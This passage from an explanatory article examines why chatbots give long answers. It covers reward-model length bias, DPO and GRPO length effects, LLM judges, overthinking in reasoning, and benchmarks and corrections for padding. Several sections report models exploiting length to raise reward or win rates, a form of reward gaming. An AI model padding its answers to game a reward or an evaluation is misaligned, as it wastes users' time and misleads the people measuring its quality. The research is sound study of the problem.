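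Preference training can also favour shorter answers. Singhal and colleagues trained another reward model on judgements of which answer was less harmful. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and training on them didn't lengthen the answers, perhaps because the safest response is often a brief refusal. A preference for flattery might shorten some answers too. Lamparth and colleagues studied eight models' responses to people Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after allowing for the model and the prompt. The effect on length therefore depends on what a company asks its annotators to reward, and requests for "helpful" answers seem the most likely to produce long ones.

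The researchers used small models by current standards and one common training recipe. A reward model with almost twice as many parameters was only slightly more accurate. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, also lengthened answers on all three datasets, though by less on WebGPT (to 164 tokens).

### Do newer reward models still favour length?

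Developers have known about the bias for several years and have tried to remove it, so the 2023 results may not describe current systems. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested four reward models trained on a widely used preference dataset released in 2024. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to be more verbose but otherwise as similar as possible. The reward models scored the verbose version higher in 60.1 per cent of pairs.

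The researchers also compared the reward models' choices with the majority of three human judgements for each pair, looking at five features of style: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. On average, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The models therefore favoured features that people, if anything, slightly disliked. This is the kind of amplification that the calculation with $d$ would predict, but the averages cover all five features and don't give the size of the effect for length. The rewriting also added some content along with the padding. In the published example, a sentence on the benefits of exercise gained long words such as "fortification", but also the advice to exercise for at least 30 minutes a day.

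A reward model used in *PIKA* (2025) favoured longer answers less strongly. It scored five answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and the highest-scoring answer was the longest 30.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance. The chosen answers were on average only 7.5 per cent longer than the rejected ones.

In some newer reward models, the length bias has reversed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where padding a solution doesn't change whether it is right. Each problem had a wrong solution of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words and a padded correct one of about 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often with or without the padding.

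None of the five passed this test. The oldest, released in 2023, couldn't tell the correct solution from the wrong one when both were of ordinary length, but usually chose the correct one when it was padded. It looked accurate only because it favored long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove any preference for verbosity, were less likely to choose the correct solution when it was padded, and could choose a concise wrong solution over a wordy correct one. That would discourage padding, but it is still a failure to judge an answer by its content. Attempts to correct for length can have other side effects, such as making a model overconfident.

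A reward model may give longer answers higher scores on average even if it penalizes padding. On a benchmark with many kinds of question, Fein and colleagues found a correlation between reward and length of 0.61 for the oldest model and 0.27 for one of the best new ones. These figures pool answers to different questions, so some of the correlation may arise because questions that call for long answers also get higher scores. That part of the correlation can't lengthen the chat model's answers, because adding two points to every possible answer to a question doesn't change which of them training favors.

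What matters for training is whether longer answers to the same question score higher. In the earlier example, if reward and length are jointly normal, the average answer grows by

$$\frac{\rho\,\sigma_R\,\sigma_\ell}{\beta}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between reward and length among answers to one question, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the standard deviations of reward and length. Length was the only thing affecting the reward in that example, so $\rho$ was 1, $\sigma_R$ was 0.3 and the growth was 90 tokens. With the same spread of rewards, a correlation of 0.72, like the one Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT, would add 65 tokens, and a correlation of 0.10 would add nine.

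The second figure is close to what Fein and colleagues found. Among 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlation averaged 0.10 across their five reward models, ignoring whether it was positive or negative. On mathematics problems it averaged about 0.08. The prompts and models differ from those of 2023, so this isn't a clean measure of progress. A negative correlation would also shorten answers. But if these reward models are typical, length should now have much less influence on training than it did in 2023. Anyone can download all five, and the reward models companies use to train their leading chatbots may behave differently.

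## Causes of long answers other than human taste

Language models may also write long answers for reasons unrelated to what annotators like. Such a cause weakens the argument more if answers would still be long without annotators' preference for length, because it is then independent of human taste. Otherwise, it only magnifies a preference that people already have.

### Direct preference optimisation

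Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without a separate reward model by computing a reward from the chat model itself. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ is the model in training, the implicit reward of an answer with $n$ tokens is

$$r(y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln\frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_0(y_t)}$$

where the probability of each token $y_t$ depends on the tokens before it. An answer has a high implicit reward if training has made the model more likely to write it. The training adjusts the model until preferred answers have higher implicit rewards than rejected ones.

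Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model this way on two sets of human comparisons, one of conversations and one of summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred answers were on average only 5 per cent longer than the rejected ones in the conversations and 8 per cent longer in the summaries, yet the trained model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. In one run on the conversations, the answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point, and further training made the answers longer but no better. GPT-4 favours longer answers, so even the early improvement may partly reflect length.

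One reason for this growth is that DPO sums over tokens. Each update raises the probability of every token in the preferred answer and lowers that of every token in the rejected one, so the longer answer contributes more to the update. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that DPO is sensitive to length, and reports that correcting for this shortened answers by 10 to 40 per cent while improving performance.

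Park and colleagues also found that the implicit reward had little or no relation to length among the answers in the data, but that length explained 30 to 46 per cent of the variation in reward among new answers written by the trained model. They conclude that the model exploits length when it moves beyond the answers it was trained on. However, part of the relation between length and reward may arise because the implicit reward is summed over tokens. A trained model tends to pick tokens that training has made more likely, so each token adds a little to the reward on average. If the average log-ratio is 0.02 per token and $\beta$ is 0.1, an answer of 80 tokens has a reward of 0.16 and one of 160 tokens has a reward of 0.32, regardless of what annotators liked about the training examples.

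DPO therefore seems to magnify the human preference for longer answers rather than replace it. When annotators reject the longer answer, the same sum over tokens pushes the model towards shorter answers, so the two effects might roughly cancel in data that doesn't favour length. Both of Park and colleagues' datasets favoured longer answers, so we can't tell from their results what would happen in data that didn't.

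### Two wrong answers in GRPO

Reinforcement learning can lengthen answers without any human judgements. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has a model write several answers to one question and compares their rewards. In mathematics, a program can give 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the answer's advantage. Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if negative.

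*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out a flaw in the next step, where GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer. Suppose a model writes four answers, two right and two wrong. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. One wrong answer has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000.

| | 100-token wrong answer | 1,000-token wrong answer |
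|---|---|---|
| Advantage of the whole answer | −1 | −1 |
| Push on each token when GRPO divides by the answer's length | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Push on each token when both are divided by 1,000 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

Under GRPO, each token in the short wrong answer is penalized ten times as strongly as each token in the long one, including the token that ends the answer. Over many updates, a model whose reasoning is going wrong becomes more likely to carry on than to stop early. Liu and colleagues propose dividing the loss for both answers by the same constant, which removes the difference. Their method, Dr. GRPO, also drops the division by the standard deviation.

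The same averaging favours brevity among correct answers, since each token in a short correct answer is reinforced more strongly. The overall effect should therefore depend on how often the model is wrong. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that hard training questions lengthen answers until the model can solve most of them. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives more direct evidence from a related training method. A model trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct answers.

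Researchers disagree about how much the flaw matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that pushes from right and wrong answers roughly balance within each GRPO step, so the flaw has little effect on training, though it has a larger one in a related method called GSPO. Liu and colleagues' own experiment suggests that the flaw explains only part of the growth. When they trained a small model on school competition mathematics, its outputs grew longer as it solved more problems, under both GRPO and the corrected method. Under GRPO, the outputs kept growing after the improvement slowed. The corrected method limited this later growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter.

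The flaw may have affected other models too. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an older method that developers often use for RLHF. Its formula doesn't divide by an answer's length, but Liu and colleagues checked five popular open-source PPO programs and found that all five did. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where dividing by length does no harm because the pieces of text are all equally long. Programmers have since published several corrections. *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes one, DAPO, that gives every token in a set of answers equal weight, and *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a practical guide, presents such corrections as standard tools. Models trained with them should be less affected.

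In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a program checked the answers, so none of the lengthening came from annotators' taste. However, most of the text in such outputs consists of intermediate steps, and a long derivation is different from a long reply to an everyday question, such as one about leftover rice.

### Language models as judges

Developers can use a language model instead of human annotators to label preference data, or use one to choose between versions of a model. If the judging model favours longer answers, training may lengthen answers even though no person has rated them.

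In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared five judges using 50 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. He assumed that an unbiased judge would call each pair a tie. He also gave the judges pairs with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple code for headings, bold text and lists. The table shows the share of pairs in which each judge chose each version, calculated from his scores with a tie counted as half.

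| Judge | Chose the longer answer | Chose markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 84% |

Three of the five judges favoured longer answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter ones. Claude chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one, so its lean may be chance. In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut one answer off partway, and each judge chose the complete answer at least 88 per cent of the time. So the judges that didn't favour expanded answers could still recognise missing content. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may behave differently.

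A judge's bias may come partly from human taste, because developers usually train the models that serve as judges on human preferences too. But judges can have stronger preferences than people. On 30 of the formatting pairs, two people chose markdown 57 per cent of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. Soumik reports no such comparison for length. If the judges also preferred long answers more strongly than people do, developers who replaced annotators with these judges would get longer answers than the annotators would have chosen.

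A strong relation between length and a judge's verdicts doesn't by itself prove bias. Park and colleagues cite earlier research in which GPT-4 was the judge and a model's win rate correlated at 0.96 with the number of distinct tokens in its answers. Repeating the same words wouldn't raise that number much, so the judge may have been responding to extra content.

### Longer answers when the model is unsure

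People sometimes talk around a question when they don't know the answer. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2025), in *Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models*, looked for something similar in 14 models. They asked the models questions with correct answers a few words long, and told them to answer as concisely as possible, in a single phrase if they could. Most questions were about long documents. Another language model labeled whether each answer contained redundant words, and its labels matched human labels on 93 of 100 answers.

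All the models gave some verbose answers. One model described a dataset of 3,029 items as very large when asked for its size. Another listed pig, donkey and rabbit when asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear, though the correct answer was bunny costumes. Other answers repeated the question or added unrequested details and symbols.

Verbose answers were also less accurate. Their recall, the share of words in the correct answer that also appeared in the model's answer, was 8.57 percentage points lower on average than that of concise answers. Every model showed a gap when its results were averaged across datasets. The extra length can't explain this, since extra words give a model more chances to include the right ones. There were exceptions on individual datasets, such as one with questions about novels and film scripts, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with verbose answers.

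It is less clear how common the behaviour was. Zhang and colleagues report that about 14 per cent of Llama 3 70B's answers were verbose. For Mistral 7B they report an average of 74 per cent, but their figures for its five datasets average only 54. They reported the same frequencies in an earlier version of the paper, *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024), which counted any answer of more than three tokens as verbose, so the frequencies may reflect that cruder test.

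The researchers measured uncertainty in four of the models and found that it rose with the length of the answer. They also looked at how the models began a few answers. When a model was confident, one informative token, such as the first part of a number, was much more likely than the others. When it was unsure, the probabilities were more even, and it tended to begin with something safe, such as the word "Average" from the question. An answer can't end there, so the model had to keep writing.

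This explanation could hold even if annotators don't like long answers, though they could also have rewarded vague or exhaustive answers during earlier training. Comparing the same models before and after preference training would help separate the two causes. The study also provides little evidence about long padded replies, since an answer could count as verbose with only a few extra words.

The results suggest that trusting longer answers can be a serious mistake. Steyvers and colleagues found that people had more confidence in a model's answer when the explanation was longer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, answers with extra words were more likely to be wrong.

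### Example answers and unknown readers

A model learns a usual length from example answers before preference training begins. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, this starting length accounted for about four-fifths of the final length on technical questions from Stack Exchange, but less than half on WebGPT.

Some of that starting length was presumably necessary, since technical questions often need long answers. But if a developer chooses long examples to train on, the model will tend to write at that length even if later annotators have no preference about length. Human taste could still be an indirect cause, because the developer may have chosen those examples for looking thorough. Singhal and colleagues' starting lengths don't show whether the developer chose long examples deliberately or the questions required them.

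The wider web text used in pretraining may also make answers longer. Quinten Farmer, a co-founder of the start-up Portola, told Fast Company Middle East that chatbots behave like typical Reddit commenters, who "say too much" to hide what they don't know. He was half joking and gave no data. Reddit is only one source of training text, and later training changes how a model replies.

Even a perfectly trained model would still have a reason to write more than a particular reader needs, because it often lacks information about what that reader already knows. In the rice example, the 35-word explanation of why reheating doesn't help takes about nine seconds to read at 240 words a minute. If one reader in five needs the explanation and would otherwise spend a minute asking for it, including it adds nine seconds for every reader but saves an average of 12. A model with no information about its readers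 should therefore include it, even though four in five would find it to be padding.

With these invented numbers, long answers save time overall, so an annotator is right to prefer them. Researchers could test the explanation by giving a model the same question with and without a description of what the reader knows. If ignorance of the reader is an important cause of long answers, the model should write much shorter ones when readers say they are experts. If it still pads those answers, the padding has another cause.

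### Why writing out the working helps

Many current models write reasoning tokens before their final answer. These tokens are closer to effort than the words in an office report, because each one requires computation. A model produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, has 36. If a model has to answer 17 × 24 + 38 × 12 immediately, it must do both multiplications and the addition before it writes anything. If it first writes 408 and 456, it can do the multiplications one at a time, then read the results and add them to get 864. Reasoning tokens give the model more computation and a place to store intermediate results.

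How much this helps depends on the problem. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of small models that can read images, both when they had to answer at once and after their usual reasoning. They also calculated what each model would have scored if someone who knew the correct answer had stopped it the first time it got there. The table shows the results for two of the models on mathematics problems with diagrams (MathVerse) and questions about science diagrams (AI2D).

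| Model and test | No reasoning | Usual reasoning | Stopped at first correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-VL, MathVerse | 26.2% | 52.8% | 68.5% |
| MM-Eureka, MathVerse | 38.6% | 48.2% | 59.5% |
| R1-VL, AI2D | 79.6% | 80.3% | 88.1% |
| MM-Eureka, AI2D | 82.1% | 82.8% | 87.8% |

Reasoning doubled R1-VL's score on the mathematics problems but added less than a point on the science diagrams. A model trained to reason at length about everything would therefore produce many tokens that made little difference.

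### Token counts as a measure of useful work

Every reasoning token uses computation, but that doesn't make the number of tokens a good signal of quality in Spence's sense, because a token uses the same amount whether or not the model is making progress. A model that is stuck may write more tokens.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, compared token counts with accuracy for eight model versions on three mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions. They had the models answer each question 25 times, sorted the answers into five groups by length and calculated the correlation between length and accuracy across the groups. It averaged −0.594 over the 32 combinations of model and test and was positive in only three, all of them for GPT-OSS-120B on its low-effort setting. The model may have been stopping too soon on that setting.

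The average probably makes length look more harmful than it is. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning and to produce more mistakes, so long answers could be less accurate even if every extra token helped. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing attempts at the same question. They had two models answer each question 48 times, then took a majority vote among the longest half of the answers and another among the shortest half. The shortest half did better in all eight comparisons, by about three percentage points on average. That is only about one problem, since each competition has about 30. For these models, extra length on a given problem did not help and may have slightly reduced accuracy.

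Chen and colleagues propose a different measure of effort. They check the model's prediction of the next token after each layer, and count a token as "deep-thinking" if the prediction settles only in about the last 15 per cent of the layers. In a model with 36 layers, that means layer 31 or later. Words such as "and" and "is" usually settle early, while the result after an equals sign tends to settle late. The share of deep-thinking tokens had an average correlation of 0.687 with accuracy. When the researchers took a vote among only the half of the answers with the highest share, the result was about as accurate as a vote among all 48, or more accurate, and used around half the tokens.

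This supports the idea that length doesn't always track effort in models, just as it doesn't in people. It is weaker evidence that late-settling tokens measure effort specifically, because a simple measure of the model's confidence did nearly as well, with an average correlation of 0.605. Filler also adds tokens that settle early, which lowers the share of late-settling tokens, so the measure may work partly by detecting filler.

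### Reasoning past the answer

Overthinking is reasoning that continues after it has stopped helping. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, measured it by interrupting six open models about every 256 tokens. At each interruption, they estimated the model's accuracy by having it answer 16 times from its reasoning so far. On average, 64.3 per cent of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy first peaked, and accuracy ended 9.03 percentage points below that peak.

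The problem set with the largest share of wasted tokens did not have the largest drop in accuracy. On a set of school competition problems, 78.8 per cent of the tokens came after accuracy peaked, and accuracy then fell by 1.83 points. On the graduate-level science questions, 61.4 per cent came after the peak, but accuracy fell by 16.98 points.

These figures probably overstate the problem, because the researchers located each peak in hindsight from noisy measurements. Suppose a model's true accuracy on a question stayed at 50 per cent however long it reasoned. With 16 answers at each of 33 points, about the number in a typical run, the highest measured accuracy would be around 75 per cent by luck, and the model would seem to have lost 25 points by continuing. Luck matters less when a model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, so the 25-point figure can't be used to correct the average.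 Guan and colleagues present the peak as a reference point and don't claim that a model could have known to stop there.

In their data on individual steps, early steps raised accuracy more often than they lowered it, while later steps mostly left it unchanged. This result doesn't depend on finding a peak, and it fits an account in which the first part of the reasoning produces most of the gain in accuracy and much of the rest is redundant.

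Caldarella and colleagues distinguish verbose overthinking, in which the model reaches the right answer and keeps it, from harmful overthinking, in which it reaches the right answer and then ends with a wrong one. The rate of harmful overthinking is the difference between the last two columns of the table above, for example 15.7 per cent for R1-VL on MathVerse. The objection about hindsight also applies to these rates, since a model may reach a right answer by luck and then lose it. But lucky answers should be more common on multiple-choice questions, and the researchers found more harmful overthinking when the models had to write their own answers (24 per cent, against 11 per cent for multiple choice).

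Cutting the reasoning short reduced verbose overthinking by up to half but didn't reduce harmful overthinking. Limiting tokens can therefore save money without making a model more reliable.

### Long reasoning and long answers

Long reasoning costs money and delays the reply, but users seldom have to read it. A long final answer also takes up their reading time. The experiments on overthinking measured only the reasoning, and Liu and colleagues measured a model's whole output, most of which was intermediate working. None of these studies shows that models write longer answers when they reason for longer.

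The flaw in GRPO and the evidence on overthinking therefore explain high bills and slow replies better than they explain padded answers. A model could reason for 8,000 tokens about leftover rice and then answer in 20 words, or it could write a padded 120-word answer without reasoning first.

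## Measuring and reducing padding in model answers

Developers who want a chatbot to pad less need a better measure of padding than word count. Some researchers test models only on questions where any extra text is probably padding. Others use ordinary questions and estimate how much an answer's length contributed to its success.

### Counting characters beyond a sufficient answer

YapBench, the benchmark that *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* introduced in January 2026, has 304 English prompts for which a short reply is enough. Sixty are inputs with little or no content, such as "help" or a row of smileys, and most of these call only for a request to clarify. Another 126 ask for a simple fact, and 118 ask for a single line of code. If $L$ is the length of the model's answer in characters and $B$ is the length of the minimal sufficient answer, the score is

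$$\max(0,\ L - B)$$

The minimal answer to "Who wrote 1984?" is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. A model that replies "George Orwell wrote 1984." uses 25, so it scores 12, the number of extra characters. The benchmark takes a model's median score for each of three kinds of prompt and averages them.

The researchers tested 76 models available at the end of December 2025. The table shows the median number of extra characters for nine of them.

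| Model | Unclear input | Simple fact | One line of code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 101 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 | 285 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 | 426 |
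| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, had the lowest average excess of the 76 models. GLM-4.5 had the highest, equivalent to about 240 extra words, or a minute's reading. The margins of error for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 overlap, so their order could be chance. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, but the correlation between release date and average excess was only 0.21 among 57 models. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong more than one time in ten.

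How much a model pads its answers can depend on the kind of prompt. GPT-5 added almost nothing to simple facts but padded heavily when the input was unclear, while GPT-4o padded mostly around code. When the whole prompt was "42", Gemini 3 Flash listed the atomic number of molybdenum, the angle of a rainbow and the shirt number of the baseball player Jackie Robinson.

YapBench, which counts only the final answer, also gives some evidence that reasoning first doesn't generally make answers longer, at least on its easy questions. Turning on reasoning made almost no difference to Claude Opus 4.5 (97 extra characters without it and 99 with it) or GPT-5.2 (87 and 90). It halved the excess for DeepSeek V3.2, from 426 to 215, and tripled it for Qwen-Plus, from 267 to 800.

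The researchers didn't check whether answers were correct, because they expected almost any model to get these questions right. When the correct answer is "George Orwell", the wrong answer "H. G. Wells" would score a perfect zero because it is shorter. The count also can't distinguish true additions from false ones. Asked for the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury, then added that Pluto has a larger diameter, even though it gave the diameters as 4,879 km for Mercury and 2,377 km for Pluto.

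Extra characters can also be useful. When asked for the largest desert in the world, Gemini 3 Pro named Antarctica and explained that a desert is a place that lacks rain or snow. Someone who expected "the Sahara" might need that explanation to believe the answer. The researchers sent the prompts without a system prompt (the standing instructions a company can add in its product), so answers in the companies' apps may be longer or shorter. The benchmark also has no requests for reports or advice, where padding may waste more time but a minimal answer is harder to define.

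*Brevity is the soul of sustainability* tested 12 models on five datasets and found that their answers were often much longer than necessary. Besides the minimal answer, they tended to contain both additional information and redundant text. Only the redundant text is clearly padding, so sorting the content, as the paper does, avoids treating useful additions as waste. However, a person or a model has to do the sorting.

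No published measurement of padding seems to cover the leading models of late 2026. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 among the models added to its rankings that September, but those rankings concern preferences and behaviour. YapBench has an online leaderboard for newer models. In April 2026, Anthropic described its new Claude Opus 4.7 as "quite verbose", which is some evidence that the problem outlasted 2025.

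### Estimating wins at equal length

For questions without a minimal answer, researchers usually compare two answers and record which one a judge prefers. AlpacaEval, an automatic test from 2023, did this for 805 instructions. A version of GPT-4 Turbo both wrote the baseline answers and judged the comparisons. For each instruction, the judge gave the probability that the tested model's answer was better than the baseline, and the average of these probabilities was the model's win rate.

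The original AlpacaEval was easy to game by asking a model for more detail. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 64.3 per cent when it was told to answer "with as much detail as possible", and 22.9 per cent when it was told to be concise while keeping all the necessary information.

They therefore estimated what each model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They began by fitting a formula that predicts the judge's preference on each instruction $x$:

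$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, $m$ is the tested model and $b$ is the baseline. The $\theta$ terms represent general quality. In the middle term, $L_m - L_b$ is the difference in length, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi$ is how strongly length affects the judge. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so the thousandth extra word matters less than the first. The last term allows for instructions that are harder for one model than for the other.

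After fitting the formula, they set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate. Suppose the quality and instruction terms add up to −0.4 on every instruction, $\phi$ is 1.2, and the model's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then about 0.91, and the predicted win rate is 63 per cent. Setting the length term to zero lowers that rate to 40 per cent.

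The table shows how the adjustment changed some published results in March 2024.

| Model | Average length, in characters | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% |
| Snorkel's version of Mistral | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% |

The downloadable Snorkel model ranked above Claude 3 Opus before the adjustment and more than ten points behind it afterwards. The adjustment also made the test harder to game, with GPT-4 Turbo's win rate now ranging only from 41.9 per cent with the concise instruction to 51.6 per cent with the detailed one.

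The adjusted rankings were also closer to those of Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers. The correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the p-value for the improvement was 0.07. If the improvement is real, it suggests that the GPT-4 Turbo judge gave length more weight than people did. It doesn't show that length deserves no credit, because Arena's voters may themselves favour long answers.

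### The same adjustment for people's votes

AlpacaEval's judge and baseline are now long out of date, but the method survives in rankings based on people's votes. Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena and then Arena, introduced its version in August 2024 under the name "style control". As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, the site already used a formula that estimated each model's strength from its wins and losses. Style control adds terms for length and for the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. With only the length term, the formula is

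$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma\,\frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B}\right)$$

where $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths and $\gamma$ is the effect of length. Dividing by the combined length makes the difference relative. Twenty extra tokens count for 0.33 when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 500 and 520. The site rescales these values so that it can compare the effects of length and formatting, then ranks the models by $\beta$ alone.

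Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If length was rescaled to standard deviations, as is usual, a length advantage of one standard deviation gave an otherwise evenly matched answer a 56 per cent chance of winning. The effect was larger than on the French site compar:IA, though the two analyses scaled length differently.

With style control, GPT-4o mini fell from sixth place to eleventh and Grok-2 mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. Adjusting for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus to fourteenth, and adjusting for formatting alone moved it to eighth. Length had by far the largest coefficient, but the coefficients describe the average effect across all votes, whereas a model's change in rank depends on how far its style differs from its rivals'. Long answers also tend to have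 more formatting, so adjusting for one also removes some of the effect of the other.

Later versions add more terms. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes adjustments for emojis and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. In May 2026, Arena added terms for two new biases in votes it had begun collecting during ordinary chats. Voters favoured both the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena was still publishing style-controlled rankings around then, since a user called andreferretti complained in *Text style control is out of sync* that Gemini 3.5 Flash was missing from them.

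In June 2026, Arena also launched a ranking of agents that doesn't rely on votes alone. It records what people do during a task, such as whether they download the files an agent produces, express disapproval or make the agent try again. Because people give these signals while using the agent, rather than in a quick vote between two answers, a long but unhelpful reply should gain less from looking thorough.

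### What a length adjustment takes away

These adjustments can remove credit that an answer deserves. A model may write more on some questions because it has useful advice to give, and win those comparisons because of the advice. The formula includes length but not usefulness, so these wins increase $\phi$, and setting the length term to zero removes the credit for them. The long, useful answer about leftover rice would lose credit just as the padded one would.

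LMSYS acknowledged this problem. For example, working through a hard question step by step makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. Its analysts said they hoped to run randomised trials, which could separate the two effects. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* also cites research that attributes the success of longer answers mainly to the extra information they contain. The same researchers propose comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length, which avoids having to predict how answers would compare at equal length.

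An experiment by Dubois and colleagues shows a similar mistake in reverse. They cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7 per cent. The truncated answers lost because their content was missing, but an early version of the adjustment corrected for their length as if that were the cause, giving an estimated win rate of 25.9 per cent at equal length. Limiting how large $\phi$ could become reduced the estimate to 12.2 per cent, still over three times the raw figure.

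*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) raises the more basic objection that many questions have no well-defined expected length, so there is no correct length at which to compare two answers. In its tests, one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23 to 29 per cent depending on the length the prompt asked for. The paper recommends stating the desired length in the instruction so that a judge can take it into account.

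Length-adjusted rankings are still useful for finding models that win largely by writing more. But developers can't use them to determine how long answers should be, and a model that rises in the rankings may not have become less wordy.

### Correcting the reward model

A reward model's scores affect training at every step, whereas a ranking affects it only indirectly. Balancing preference data by length, as in the 2023 experiments, requires training a new reward model, so several methods instead adjust the scores of an existing one. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes two of these methods and compares them with a newer one.

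The simpler one subtracts a fixed amount for each character:

$$R' = R - 0.001 \times \text{characters}$$

An answer that is 1,000 characters longer than another must score one point higher before the length penalty to tie with it. The penalty discourages padding, but it applies equally to useful text.

The other method, locally weighted regression, estimates the typical score of answers at each length and subtracts it. If answers of about 200 words typically score 2.0 and those of about 400 words typically score 3.5, a 400-word answer that scores 3.7 gets a corrected score of 0.2. A 200-word answer that scores 2.6 gets 0.6 and now ranks higher. The correction follows whatever relationship the scores have with length, so it can handle a reward model that stops favouring longer answers beyond 500 words. But it treats the whole relationship as bias, so if longer answers really are better on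 average, it also removes the credit they earned for being better.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove length from the reward model's internal calculations. Before a reward model gives a score, it represents the question and answer as a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$. The researchers collected these lists for concise and padded versions of correct solutions to school mathematics problems. They averaged the lists for each version and subtracted one average from the other. After rescaling, this gave them $\mathbf{p}$, the direction in which the numbers tend to move when a solution gets longer. For any new answer, they then calculated

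$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

which removes the part of $\mathbf{h}$ that lies along $\mathbf{p}$ and leaves the rest unchanged. The reward model computes its score from $\mathbf{h}'$.

They tested the correction on the comparisons where newer reward models had penalised padding. The table shows how often four reward models scored a correct solution above a wrong one.

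| Reward model | Concise correct solution, before | After | Padded correct solution, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
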